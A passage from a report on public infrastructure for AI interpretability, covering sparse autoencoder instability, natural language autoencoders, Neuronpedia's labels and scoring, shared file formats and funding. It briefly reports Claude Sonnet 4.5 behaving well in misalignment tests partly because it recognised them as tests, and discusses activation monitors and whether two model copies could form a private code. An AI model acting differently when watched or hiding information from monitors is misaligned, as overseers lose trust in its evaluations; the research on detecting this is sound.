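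The degree of instability depends on the design. SAEs trained with the older ReLU-and-penalty recipe agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, found that over 90% of features matched. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Dictionary size is also hard to choose, because there is no obvious point at which to stop adding features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) moved features from a large SAE into a small one. Some could replace features the small SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, which showed that the small dictionary was incomplete. Leask then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many features were combinations of others, as a feature for Einstein might combine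 "scientist", "German" and "famous". A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its entries aren't the smallest units of meaning.

Ghosh and colleagues draw a more charitable reading from two other studies. Lan and colleagues found that sets of features span similar spaces even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small regions of activation space that do recur. On this view, two SAEs capture the same underlying structure but divide it into features differently. This supports the idea that SAEs measure something real, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to cite a particular feature.

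More data alone can't remove the ambiguity. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. One is that the training objective has a single best set of features, apart from their order. If several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one the SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose attribute the ambiguity to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle.

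A convincing feature dictionary is also weak evidence that its features reflect anything the model learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a public dictionary, one such test would be to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and publish the results.

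A released SAE can still serve as a common reference, because people who use the same file can cite the same feature number and check each other's work. But they can't assume its list of features is complete, so the absence of a feature for deception, for example, is no evidence that the model lacks that concept.

Because a dictionary's features can vary between training runs, the details of how it was made also matter more. Balagansky and colleagues reported successfully matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the first Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind that every SAE in that collection had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the matches. A low-compute improvement would be to train every public dictionary with two or three seeds and mark the features that recur. With the activations already on disk, each extra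 run on the Kimi data would take about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 476 for collecting the activations.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

AxBench suggests that SAEs don't make up for their instability by steering models better than the alternatives. In its results, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reached a similar conclusion from its own work in 2024. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change, SAEs did worse than linear probes and steering vectors. A steering vector is often just the difference between the activations from two contrasting prompts, which the researcher adds to the model's activations during a run. A linear probe on Kimi K2 would have 7,169 parameters, about 130,000 times fewer than the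 SAE.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. To build a probe for a concept, a researcher has to think of the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Nanda agrees that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected.

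The reply seems right, and it also makes the seed problem somewhat less serious. A tool for suggesting hypotheses doesn't have to find every concept, since a researcher will test each suggestion by other means. Such a tool is worth having, but it is much less than early supporters hoped for. They hoped that SAEs would list all of a model's features, so that someone could check whether the model would ever lie.

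Anthropic still used SAEs in this way in mid-2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe researchers searching transcripts of worrying behaviour for active features, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. The number of active features makes this difficult. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 feature activations, and many concern only syntax or word choice. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the model's activations over each turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, so the same answer would produce only 50 feature activations.

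They compared the two kinds of SAE, the ordinary one for single tokens and the averaged one for whole turns, on a small Qwen model. In one example, the model had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's top feature related to incorrect answers in number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. But they were worse for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% correct against 95% for the ordinary features. The two kinds are thus good for different purposes, and a public collection would need both.

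A more radical challenge comes from Goodfire, the company that harvested Kimi's activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that modern models' own neurons are mostly legible. From preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons' "poles" (roughly, their positive and negative sides) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Where a neuron seems to have unrelated functions, the essay usually finds that one developed gradually from another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

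If this is right, the seed problem disappears. Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who downloads the weights has the same neurons, numbered the same way, and a public catalogue would need only labels. But Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. testingthewaters (2026) objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that they also depend on which texts the researchers tried. Explanations that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, or on attempts to bypass its safety training. Those inputs matter most for safety, so this is a serious gap until somebody tests the explanations on them.

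### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English instead of using a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the method at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the activation verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The other, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from and tries to reproduce the activation from the description.

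Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers begin with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. The two then train together without Claude's summaries. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation, and the reconstructor learns from its errors.

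The check on quality is the fraction of variance explained:

```
score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)
```

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. NLAs score 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 once finished.

A good score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that people interpret the description correctly. For instance, the two copies might have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

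The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description indicated a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although this worked only about half the time.

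The main weakness is confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False statements like this are common, and further training doesn't make them rarer. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a statement that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting true statements hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true.

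All of these checks concern statements about the input text, which a reader can verify. People most want an NLA to report what the model suspects or intends, but nobody can check those statements directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser might draw conclusions beyond what the activation contains. An SAE does little more than multiply matrices, so it has less scope to add unsupported information.

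NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and use. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which is more than the harvest from Kimi took, even though Kimi has about 37 times as many parameters. Each description takes around 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation means generating about half a million tokens. A finished SAE is a file that a researcher can apply with almost no compute, but an NLA needs GPUs every time someone asks a question. Neuronpedia, which runs NLAs for two open models, by default limits each user to 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each.

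Lin and Chanin combined the two methods by giving SAE directions to Gemma's verbaliser, which sometimes produced sensible labels for the features. This could cost less than using a leading commercial model to write the labels. They stress that the test was unscientific and that they don't know why it works.

### Changing priorities at the laboratories

The teams that built some of the largest dictionaries have since moved their main effort elsewhere. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious reverse-engineering was no longer their main goal. They now choose a concrete safety problem and find a task that measures progress on it. They turn to more complicated methods only when simpler ones (prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning) have failed.

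Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in tests for misalignment, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the activations during the evaluation. The model then seemed to stop treating the scenario as a test, and the evaluation became informative again. This method needed full access to the model's activations but didn't need a feature dictionary.

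Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has moved from trying to explain models completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts, to work that should help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Another is that incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, have created demand for investigations into what a model was doing and why. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes a poorer guide, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

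Even the newer tools change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients averaged over many tokens to build a single matrix for each layer that translates an activation into the words it represents. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had released a replacement, the J++ lens, which mostly works better because it discards groups of tokens with noisy gradients. A public body that had already computed the original lenses for fifty models would have had to compute new ones for every model.

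A company that needs results within 18 months may drop work that a public funder could sensibly support for ten years, so laboratories' priorities don't show whether the science is sound. The ambitious approach also still has some commercial backing. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. But the low overlap between seeds and the losses to simple probes are experimental results, and they are reasons for caution whatever companies do.

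A public funder is probably safest paying for what every method needs: GPUs with large open models on them, software that can quickly read and change activations, and people who can run it. The same equipment can train an SAE, an NLA or a probe, compute a Jacobian lens, or examine neurons. A dictionary takes a few hundred GPU-hours per layer, so a shared facility could make one when a group of researchers asks for it, publish the file and the recipe, and delete the activations.

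Building a collection on the scale of Gemma Scope 2 risks much more effort on one method and one family of models. An SAE works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, or on close relatives of that model. A successor can arrive quickly, as when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about a year after K2 Thinking. The effort makes most sense for a model that many groups have agreed to keep studying after better ones appear, as they did with GPT-2.

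## Publishing results in a common database and common formats

A newly trained SAE is a large file of unlabeled numbers. Before other researchers can use it, somebody has to find the texts that activate each feature, suggest what the feature means and put the results where people can search them. Neuronpedia does this for many of the best-known public SAEs. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. It is now an open-source platform that combines a public database with tools for experimenting on models.

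### From a file to a feature page

The makers of a dictionary start the process of uploading it to Neuronpedia by filling in a short form. Neuronpedia promises a reply within 72 hours and describes the upload as still "somewhat manual" in *Upload Your SAEs*. Much of the preparation relies on SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs from Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. A companion package, *SAEDashboard*, assembles the page for each feature.

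Gemma Scope 2 has a dictionary of about 262,000 features for layer 53 of the largest Gemma 3 chat model. Neuronpedia tested feature 46012 on 238,145 texts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in total, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The feature was active on 0.017% of the tokens, or roughly 21,000.

A feature page normally shows the texts on which the feature was most active, with its activation strength at each token. It also lists the output tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Feature 46012 promotes the letter "j", along with similar letters in the Arabic, Devanagari and Thai scripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labelled it "for and let loops with j", presumably because many of the example texts were computer code. The letters from other scripts suggest this label is too narrow. Nobody has scored the label, but a reader can test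 it by typing in text and seeing where the feature becomes active.

Every feature has a permanent address made up of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, adding `/api/feature/` to the web address returns the same data in machine-readable form. Users can also steer a model with its features.

Neuronpedia users can search for features by label, or run a text through the model and see which features respond most. Searching by label finds a feature only if its label is right, so anyone looking for something as important as deception should try both.

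For larger studies, researchers can download the data in bulk or run their own copy of the platform. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, March 2025) reported more than 60 million features and similar items, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations, from 11 models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemma Scope 2 then added over 64 million features, so the total should be above 120 million. The home page still advertises a search over 50 million, which either is an old figure or counts only the searchable ones.

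The home page also gives the database's size as more than five terabytes and lists about 40 models, but none of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi models. Besides features, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons from 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

### Writing and scoring labels

Neuronpedia first tried to get labels from volunteers through an online game. Players wrote over 10,000 explanations of neurons, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But labeling a dictionary with 262,000 features requires a faster method, so language models now write nearly all the labels.

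A feature's label depends heavily on the method used to generate it. Neuronpedia's older method showed the labelling model the tokens on which a feature was active, so it often missed features that predict the next token. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active just before the digit 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". A newer method that also lists the tokens that come next produced the label "say 8".

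A later method, described in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. This method still makes obvious mistakes. For one Gemma Scope 2 feature, the stored label is several hundred words of the labelling model's reasoning, which breaks off at "Let's reconsider". In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of the labels for the first Gemma Scope. A paper that quoted an old label may no longer match the page it cites, although the feature hasn't changed.

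Scores are meant to show which labels deserve trust. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, developed two common methods. In detection, a language model acting as judge reads the label and decides which of several texts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia calculates the fuzzing score as follows:

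```
score = (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected) / 2
```

Neuronpedia's formula averages the share of active texts the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts it rejects. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 active texts and rejects 70 of 100 inactive ones, the label scores 0.80. Guessing gives 0.50 on average. Other researchers use plain accuracy, which is how *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) calculates its detection score. If only one text in five is active, a judge that always answers "no" gets 0.80 on plain accuracy but 0.50 on Neuronpedia's formula. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

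The number of texts matters too. Neuronpedia lists the settings for *eleuther_fuzz* as 100 active and 100 inactive texts, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes stored runs with 20 active texts and only five inactive ones. In those runs, one wrong answer on an inactive text changes the score by 0.1.

### How a bad label can score well

Chen also found a more basic problem in 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut most of the active texts so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token, the ninth of 17. In the inactive texts, the marks almost never fell there. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark and ignores the label and the words. It scored 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language model judges.

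The 0.979 score is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the scoring code. If the marks in the inactive texts fell at random positions instead, the rule would score about 0.88, which is still above the judges' average but no longer a clear win on most runs. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

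This doesn't show that the judges used the shortcut. It gave the wrong answer in only 16 cases for each judge, and the judges rarely followed it in those cases. Chen also tested a commercial decision model called Jev on texts cut at random places. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled, so the labels do contain information. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is poor evidence for any one label when a rule that ignores the label does better on the same test.

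Scores also often fail to separate trained networks from untrained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, labels for the random models' features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". The most common labels in this collection concern grammatical number and gender, so it probably has more duplicates than a whole dictionary would. Some features that share a label are in different layers, so their addresses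 can distinguish them. McCann proposes testing whether a label helps a judge tell the texts that activate a feature from those that activate its closest neighbours.

*DECODE* (2026) describes another fault, feature absorption, that scoring features one at a time misses. A feature seems to stand for one concept, but in some cases, with no obvious pattern, it stays inactive and a different feature responds. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "short" because that word has its own feature. Each feature looks sensible separately, but anyone who uses the first to detect words beginning with S will miss some.

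### What the Protein Data Bank did differently

The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, developed its present rules over decades. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened it in 1971 with seven structures. Depositing data was voluntary, and many crystallographers published papers without releasing the atomic coordinates behind them. In its 1989 guidelines, the International Union of Crystallography asked authors to deposit both the coordinates and the X-ray measurements, although they could keep the coordinates private for a year and the measurements for four. Journals and funders, including part of the US National Institutes of Health, adopted the guidelines. By the late 1990s leading journals expected authors to release their coordinates on publication, and in 2008 the PDB began requiring the X-ray measurements.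 It now holds well over 200,000 structures.

When a researcher deposits a crystal structure, software checks its bond lengths and angles, looks for atoms that are too close together, and compares the structure with the X-ray measurements. Crystallographers leave out some of the measurements, usually 5–10%, while they build the structure. They then calculate how badly the finished structure predicts the part they left out:

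```
R-free = sum of |observed − predicted| / sum of observed
```

A good protein structure often has an R-free of 0.20 to 0.25, and the known baseline for atoms in random positions is about 0.59. A curator reviews each entry, and the PDB publishes a validation report that ranks it against other entries.

These rules have exposed bad data. In 2007 crystallographers examined the measurements behind a published structure of C3b, an immune protein, and found them physically implausible. A university investigation later concluded that the structure was probably fabricated. But the checks miss some errors. In 2006 a laboratory retracted five papers because its own software had swapped two columns of data, and the error was discovered only after another group published the structure of a related protein.

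| | PDB | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who requires deposition? | Journals and funders | Apparently nobody |
| What evidence comes with an entry? | Coordinates and X-ray measurements | Example texts and activations, but often few details of training |
| Who checks the entry? | Software and a curator check every one | Some labels have scores and many have none |
| Do readers know what a meaningless entry would score? | Yes | No |
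| Can readers test an entry themselves? | They can reanalyse the data, but need a laboratory to repeat the experiment | Often, by typing in their own text |

The last row is an advantage for Neuronpedia, since almost anyone can find a counterexample to a label in a few minutes. The missing training details are more serious. For a feature from Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists the SAE's source file, dataset, number format and place in the model. It doesn't list the random seed or the number of training tokens, although both affect which features an SAE learns.

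A protein structure is also more stable than a learned feature. The protein exists whether or not anybody has crystallised it, and two laboratories that study it under the same conditions should find nearly the same arrangement of atoms. A second SAE training run may not find the same feature. New models also replace old ones, whereas haemoglobin is the same molecule it was in 1971. Proteins do change shape, though, and the PDB has separate entries for haemoglobin with and without oxygen. Neuronpedia's neurons and attention heads are closer to proteins than learned features are, because they belong to the model itself.

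The most famous use of the PDB came about half a century after it opened, when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on its structures to predict the shapes of other proteins. Researchers have begun to use feature labels in a similar way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learn to explain features and compares their explanations with automatic labels. It attributes 43.5% of the apparent mistakes to low-quality labels and only 27% to real errors by the explaining model. Low-quality labels therefore already limit what researchers can learn from the collection.

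### One layer under several names

Researchers who want to repeat an experiment on another model first have to find the corresponding place in that model. This is harder than it should be because Hugging Face's library uses each architecture's own names. The table shows how a researcher reaches the output of the sixth layer.

| Software | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
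| TransformerLens | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[5]` | `model.layers_output[5]` |

The form of the data can change as well. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen return. A layer used to return a tuple, a container whose first item held the activations for all the prompts, but now it returns the activations directly. Code that still asks for the first item may therefore get only the first prompt's activations. A steering experiment on 32 prompts could then change just one of them without any error message, and the researcher would conclude that steering hardly works. The software also ran normally in the retracted protein papers, despite the swapped columns.

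Dumas's nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the main parts of each model the same names and always returns activations in the same form. It supports more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families, or 21 by another count in the same paper. When a researcher loads a model, nnterp checks four things automatically:

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- attention weights add up to 1
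- an intervention changes the model's output
- skipping a layer has effects only where it should

These tests caught the change in version 4.54 on the day it appeared. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can still miss subtle bugs, especially in the code that reads attention weights.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses the term "hook point" for a named place where a researcher can attach a hook. The library originally kept these names consistent across models by rewriting each architecture from scratch, which took manual work and could introduce small numerical differences from the original model. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the library can now wrap Hugging Face's own version of a model instead, and it still accepts the old names. This is useful because published records use those names. For example, the Llama Scope page gives the SAE's location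 as `blocks.17.hook_resid_post`, and without that name a researcher might apply the SAE to the wrong activations.

In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using NNsight for several of its models. By the end of August it had built a replacement called interp-engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard hook points that work across architectures from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The engine builds on vLLM, and for large models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash it processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's library.

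Lin's team compared its engine's outputs with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. The team found "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines" and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't list the errors, so readers can't tell which published experiments they may have affected. The team also published the comparison scripts, which anyone can rerun. Such comparisons are probably the most useful part of the project for other researchers, although they can't reveal a mistake that every engine shares.

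### A shared file format for circuits

The Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku required a record of how features influence each other. Researchers use an attribution graph for this, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer on one prompt. Anthropic released software for making these graphs in 2025, along with a viewer on Neuronpedia. The features usually come from transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate a feed-forward block.

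Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* defines the file format, which Lin's team based on Anthropic's. This fragment contains one feature and one connection:

```json
"nodes": [{"node_id": "0_253_1", "layer": "0", "feature": 253, "ctx_idx": 1,
           "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder",
           "jsNodeId": "0_253-0", "clerp": "my label for this feature"}],
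"links": [{"source": "E_2_0", "target": "0_253_1", "weight": 12.96}]
```

The node is feature 253 in layer 0, at token position 1. Its label is in the `clerp` field. The link records a contribution of 12.96 from an input token. A complete file must also include the prompt, its tokens, the model and a name for the graph.

Several groups already benefit from the common format. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their graph software separately from Anthropic's. Neuronpedia nevertheless displays graphs from all three. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael Kenney that reads any compatible graph and searches it for small recurring patterns, a technique from systems biology. When OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, added attention to its graphs, Neuronpedia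 made the new fields optional, so older files remained valid.

The format does not require a graph file to record the software that produced the graph, the software's settings or the addresses of the transcoders. A graph can therefore pass the check without identifying the dictionary that its feature numbers refer to, which makes those numbers nearly useless to anyone else. The format's definition has a version number, 1.0.0, but the files have no field for it, so later programs will have no direct way to determine which version a graph follows.

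### Astronomy's experience with FITS

Astronomers designed FITS, the Flexible Image Transport System, in the late 1970s to move images between observatories whose computers stored numbers differently, and they still use it. A FITS file begins with 80-character lines of plain text. The line `NAXIS = 2` means that the data form a two-dimensional image, and other lines give its width, its height and the number of bits per pixel. Someone who had never heard of FITS could probably work out from these lines how to read the file.

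The International Astronomical Union endorsed the FITS format in 1982. Its maintainers follow a rule called "once FITS, always FITS", under which no change to the standard may make an existing file invalid. Astronomers can therefore open images from the early 1980s with current software, and one program can handle data from hundreds of telescopes. The Vatican Library chose FITS to preserve scans of its manuscripts.

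The same rule makes old decisions very hard to undo. In *Learning from FITS*, Thomas and colleagues (2015) argued that the format was becoming outdated. Names in the header can have at most eight characters, very large datasets are awkward to handle, and the format has no good way to describe complicated relationships between pieces of data. Files don't state which version of the standard they follow, so software can't easily treat old and new files differently. Some projects had already moved to other formats, and the paper warned that astronomy could lose its common format.

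FITS was probably worth it, because by the time critics complained about the format, it had already given them more than thirty years of readable data. But a standard for interpretability would be harder to make work. Images are still grids of numbers, as they were in 1979, while interpretability researchers have moved between neurons, SAE features, transcoders and written descriptions within a few years.

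### What to standardise now

The safest details to standardize are those that researchers will need whichever method wins. Every published result should identify the exact version of the model, the place in the model and the dictionary file, preferably with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes). An SAE should come with its random seed, training data and number of training tokens. These details fit in a few lines and take almost no effort to record during training, but they may be impossible to recover later. Each label needs a date, the method that produced it and a version number, so that a citation still makes sense after Neuronpedia replaces the label.

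Hook points are also ready for a common standard. Transformers from GPT-2 to the latest Gemma have residual streams and attention heads, and programs could translate automatically between the several existing naming schemes. The numerical tests matter more than the choice of names, since a wrong name usually produces an error message, while a changed tuple may not. File formats should include a version number and leave room for new fields, which would avoid two of the problems with FITS.

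Label scores should be published with baselines before anyone sets a minimum score. Neuronpedia could show the scores that a shuffled label and the best rule that ignores the label get on the same texts. These would serve the same purpose as the R-factor of 0.59 for randomly placed atoms in crystallography. If journals required a fuzzing score of 0.8 today, researchers could meet the requirement with uninformative labels.

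It is too early to decide what the basic entry in such a database should be. Lindsey and colleagues point out that transcoders can break up structures that the model represents as a whole. For example, there is evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a collection of features for particular combinations of numbers. A standard that required every result to be a list of features would preserve that distortion and have no natural place for an NLA's paragraphs of text.

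A requirement to deposit every dictionary should wait for the same reason. Crystallographers adopted their guidelines 18 years after the PDB opened, when they largely agreed on what a structure was and how to test one. For now, journals could require only that authors release the SAE or transcoder behind any feature they cite, stored wherever they choose. For the Kimi dictionary described earlier, that would be a 1.9-gigabyte file.

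## Paying for upkeep

Storing the 1.9-gigabyte Kimi dictionary costs about four cents a month, at a monthly rate of $20 per terabyte. Letting other people search it, test it on new text and experiment on the model behind it costs far more, and those costs continue long after its makers publish their paper.

Building, running and maintaining a shared facility are separate costs. Building includes writing the server software, training a dictionary and generating the labels, and it ends when the thing works. Running costs are mostly GPUs, storage and network traffic, and they rise with the number of users. Maintenance is mostly people's time. Somebody has to repair the code when another library changes, add new models and answer questions, even in a month when nobody new signs up. Some rough annual figures show the proportions:

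- 5 terabytes of stored data, at $20 per terabyte a month: $1,200
- one server with eight GPUs, at $3 per GPU-hour: 8 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $210,000
- two engineers, if each costs their employer $200,000: $400,000

Grants usually pay for building infrastructure, because a project with a clear result and an end date is easy to describe in an application. Decode Research, for example, used Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, to seek money for generating 40 million feature pages and labels for the first Gemma Scope. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Decode Research planned to spend all the money on generating the pages and labels, which left nothing for keeping them online.

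### NDIF's four-year award

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF over four years, or $2.25 million a year. The agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to the entry *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* in HigherGov's database of US government awards. NSF first committed $1,609,400 and had raised this to $6,191,643 by August 2025, leaving about $2.8 million of the announced total uncommitted. The entry showed no money from outside the federal government and no renewal. As of December 2026, the award has less than 17 months left.

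The award covers the service, the NNsight library and a national training programme. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes workshops for students and researchers across the country and a partnership with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The GPUs belong to NCSA, whose clusters NSF funds through other awards. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also lists NDIF among the projects that use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. So $9 million understates what NDIF costs the public, and the service depends on several funding decisions.

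NSF sometimes pays for operations under a separate award. One example is FABRIC, a national testbed for research on computer networks, which is unrelated to NDIF despite the similar name. HigherGov's *Fabric Operations* records an award of $14.6 million to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, from October 2023 to September 2027. That is about $3.65 million a year for a facility that NSF had already paid to build. NDIF could ask for the same kind of award, although FABRIC's also ends after four years.

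### Neuronpedia's run of short grants

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia with a three-month grant, apparently of $25,000, from a fund in the effective altruism movement. Austin Chen added $2,500 through Manifund to reward Lin for building a working demo. Chen estimated that the demo's engineering would have cost $10,000–20,000 on the open market. By 9 February 2024 all the grants had run out, and Lin was paying the bills himself.

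Lin asked donors for $250,000 to keep the site going for a year. The monthly items in the request add up as follows:

| Item | Cost over a year |
|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $60,000–84,000 |
| Total | $222,000–270,000 |

Servers and databases made up about a fifth of the total. Most of the money would have paid one person to keep working on the site. Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week as its only programmer, designer and fundraiser, and described $250,000 as close to the minimum and $500,000 as ideal. At the time, Neuronpedia hosted only GPT-2 small, which can run without a GPU. It now lists about 40 models, some of them far larger, so servers probably make up a bigger share of the costs today.

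The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other technologies, then funded Neuronpedia for a year. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Anthropic among its other supporters, without giving amounts. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Lin as the primary contributor and reports no plans to make money from the site. Small donations seem to matter little, since Decode's public donation page lists only one donor, David Chanin, who has trained many of the SAEs on Neuronpedia.

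This mix of funders protects Neuronpedia from losing all its funding at once, but it raises a question about independence. Five of the nine releases featured on its home page come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. This could be because Anthropic publishes a lot of good interpretability research, but readers can't tell whether a donor's methods get more prominence than a rival's. Neuronpedia could publish rules for choosing featured releases at no cost.

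### Two biology databases that lost their grants

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database about thale cress, a small weed that plant biologists study the way other biologists study mice. NSF began funding it in 1999. *Leading plant database goes subscription* (2013) reported that about 60,000 scientists used it, viewing over a million pages a month.

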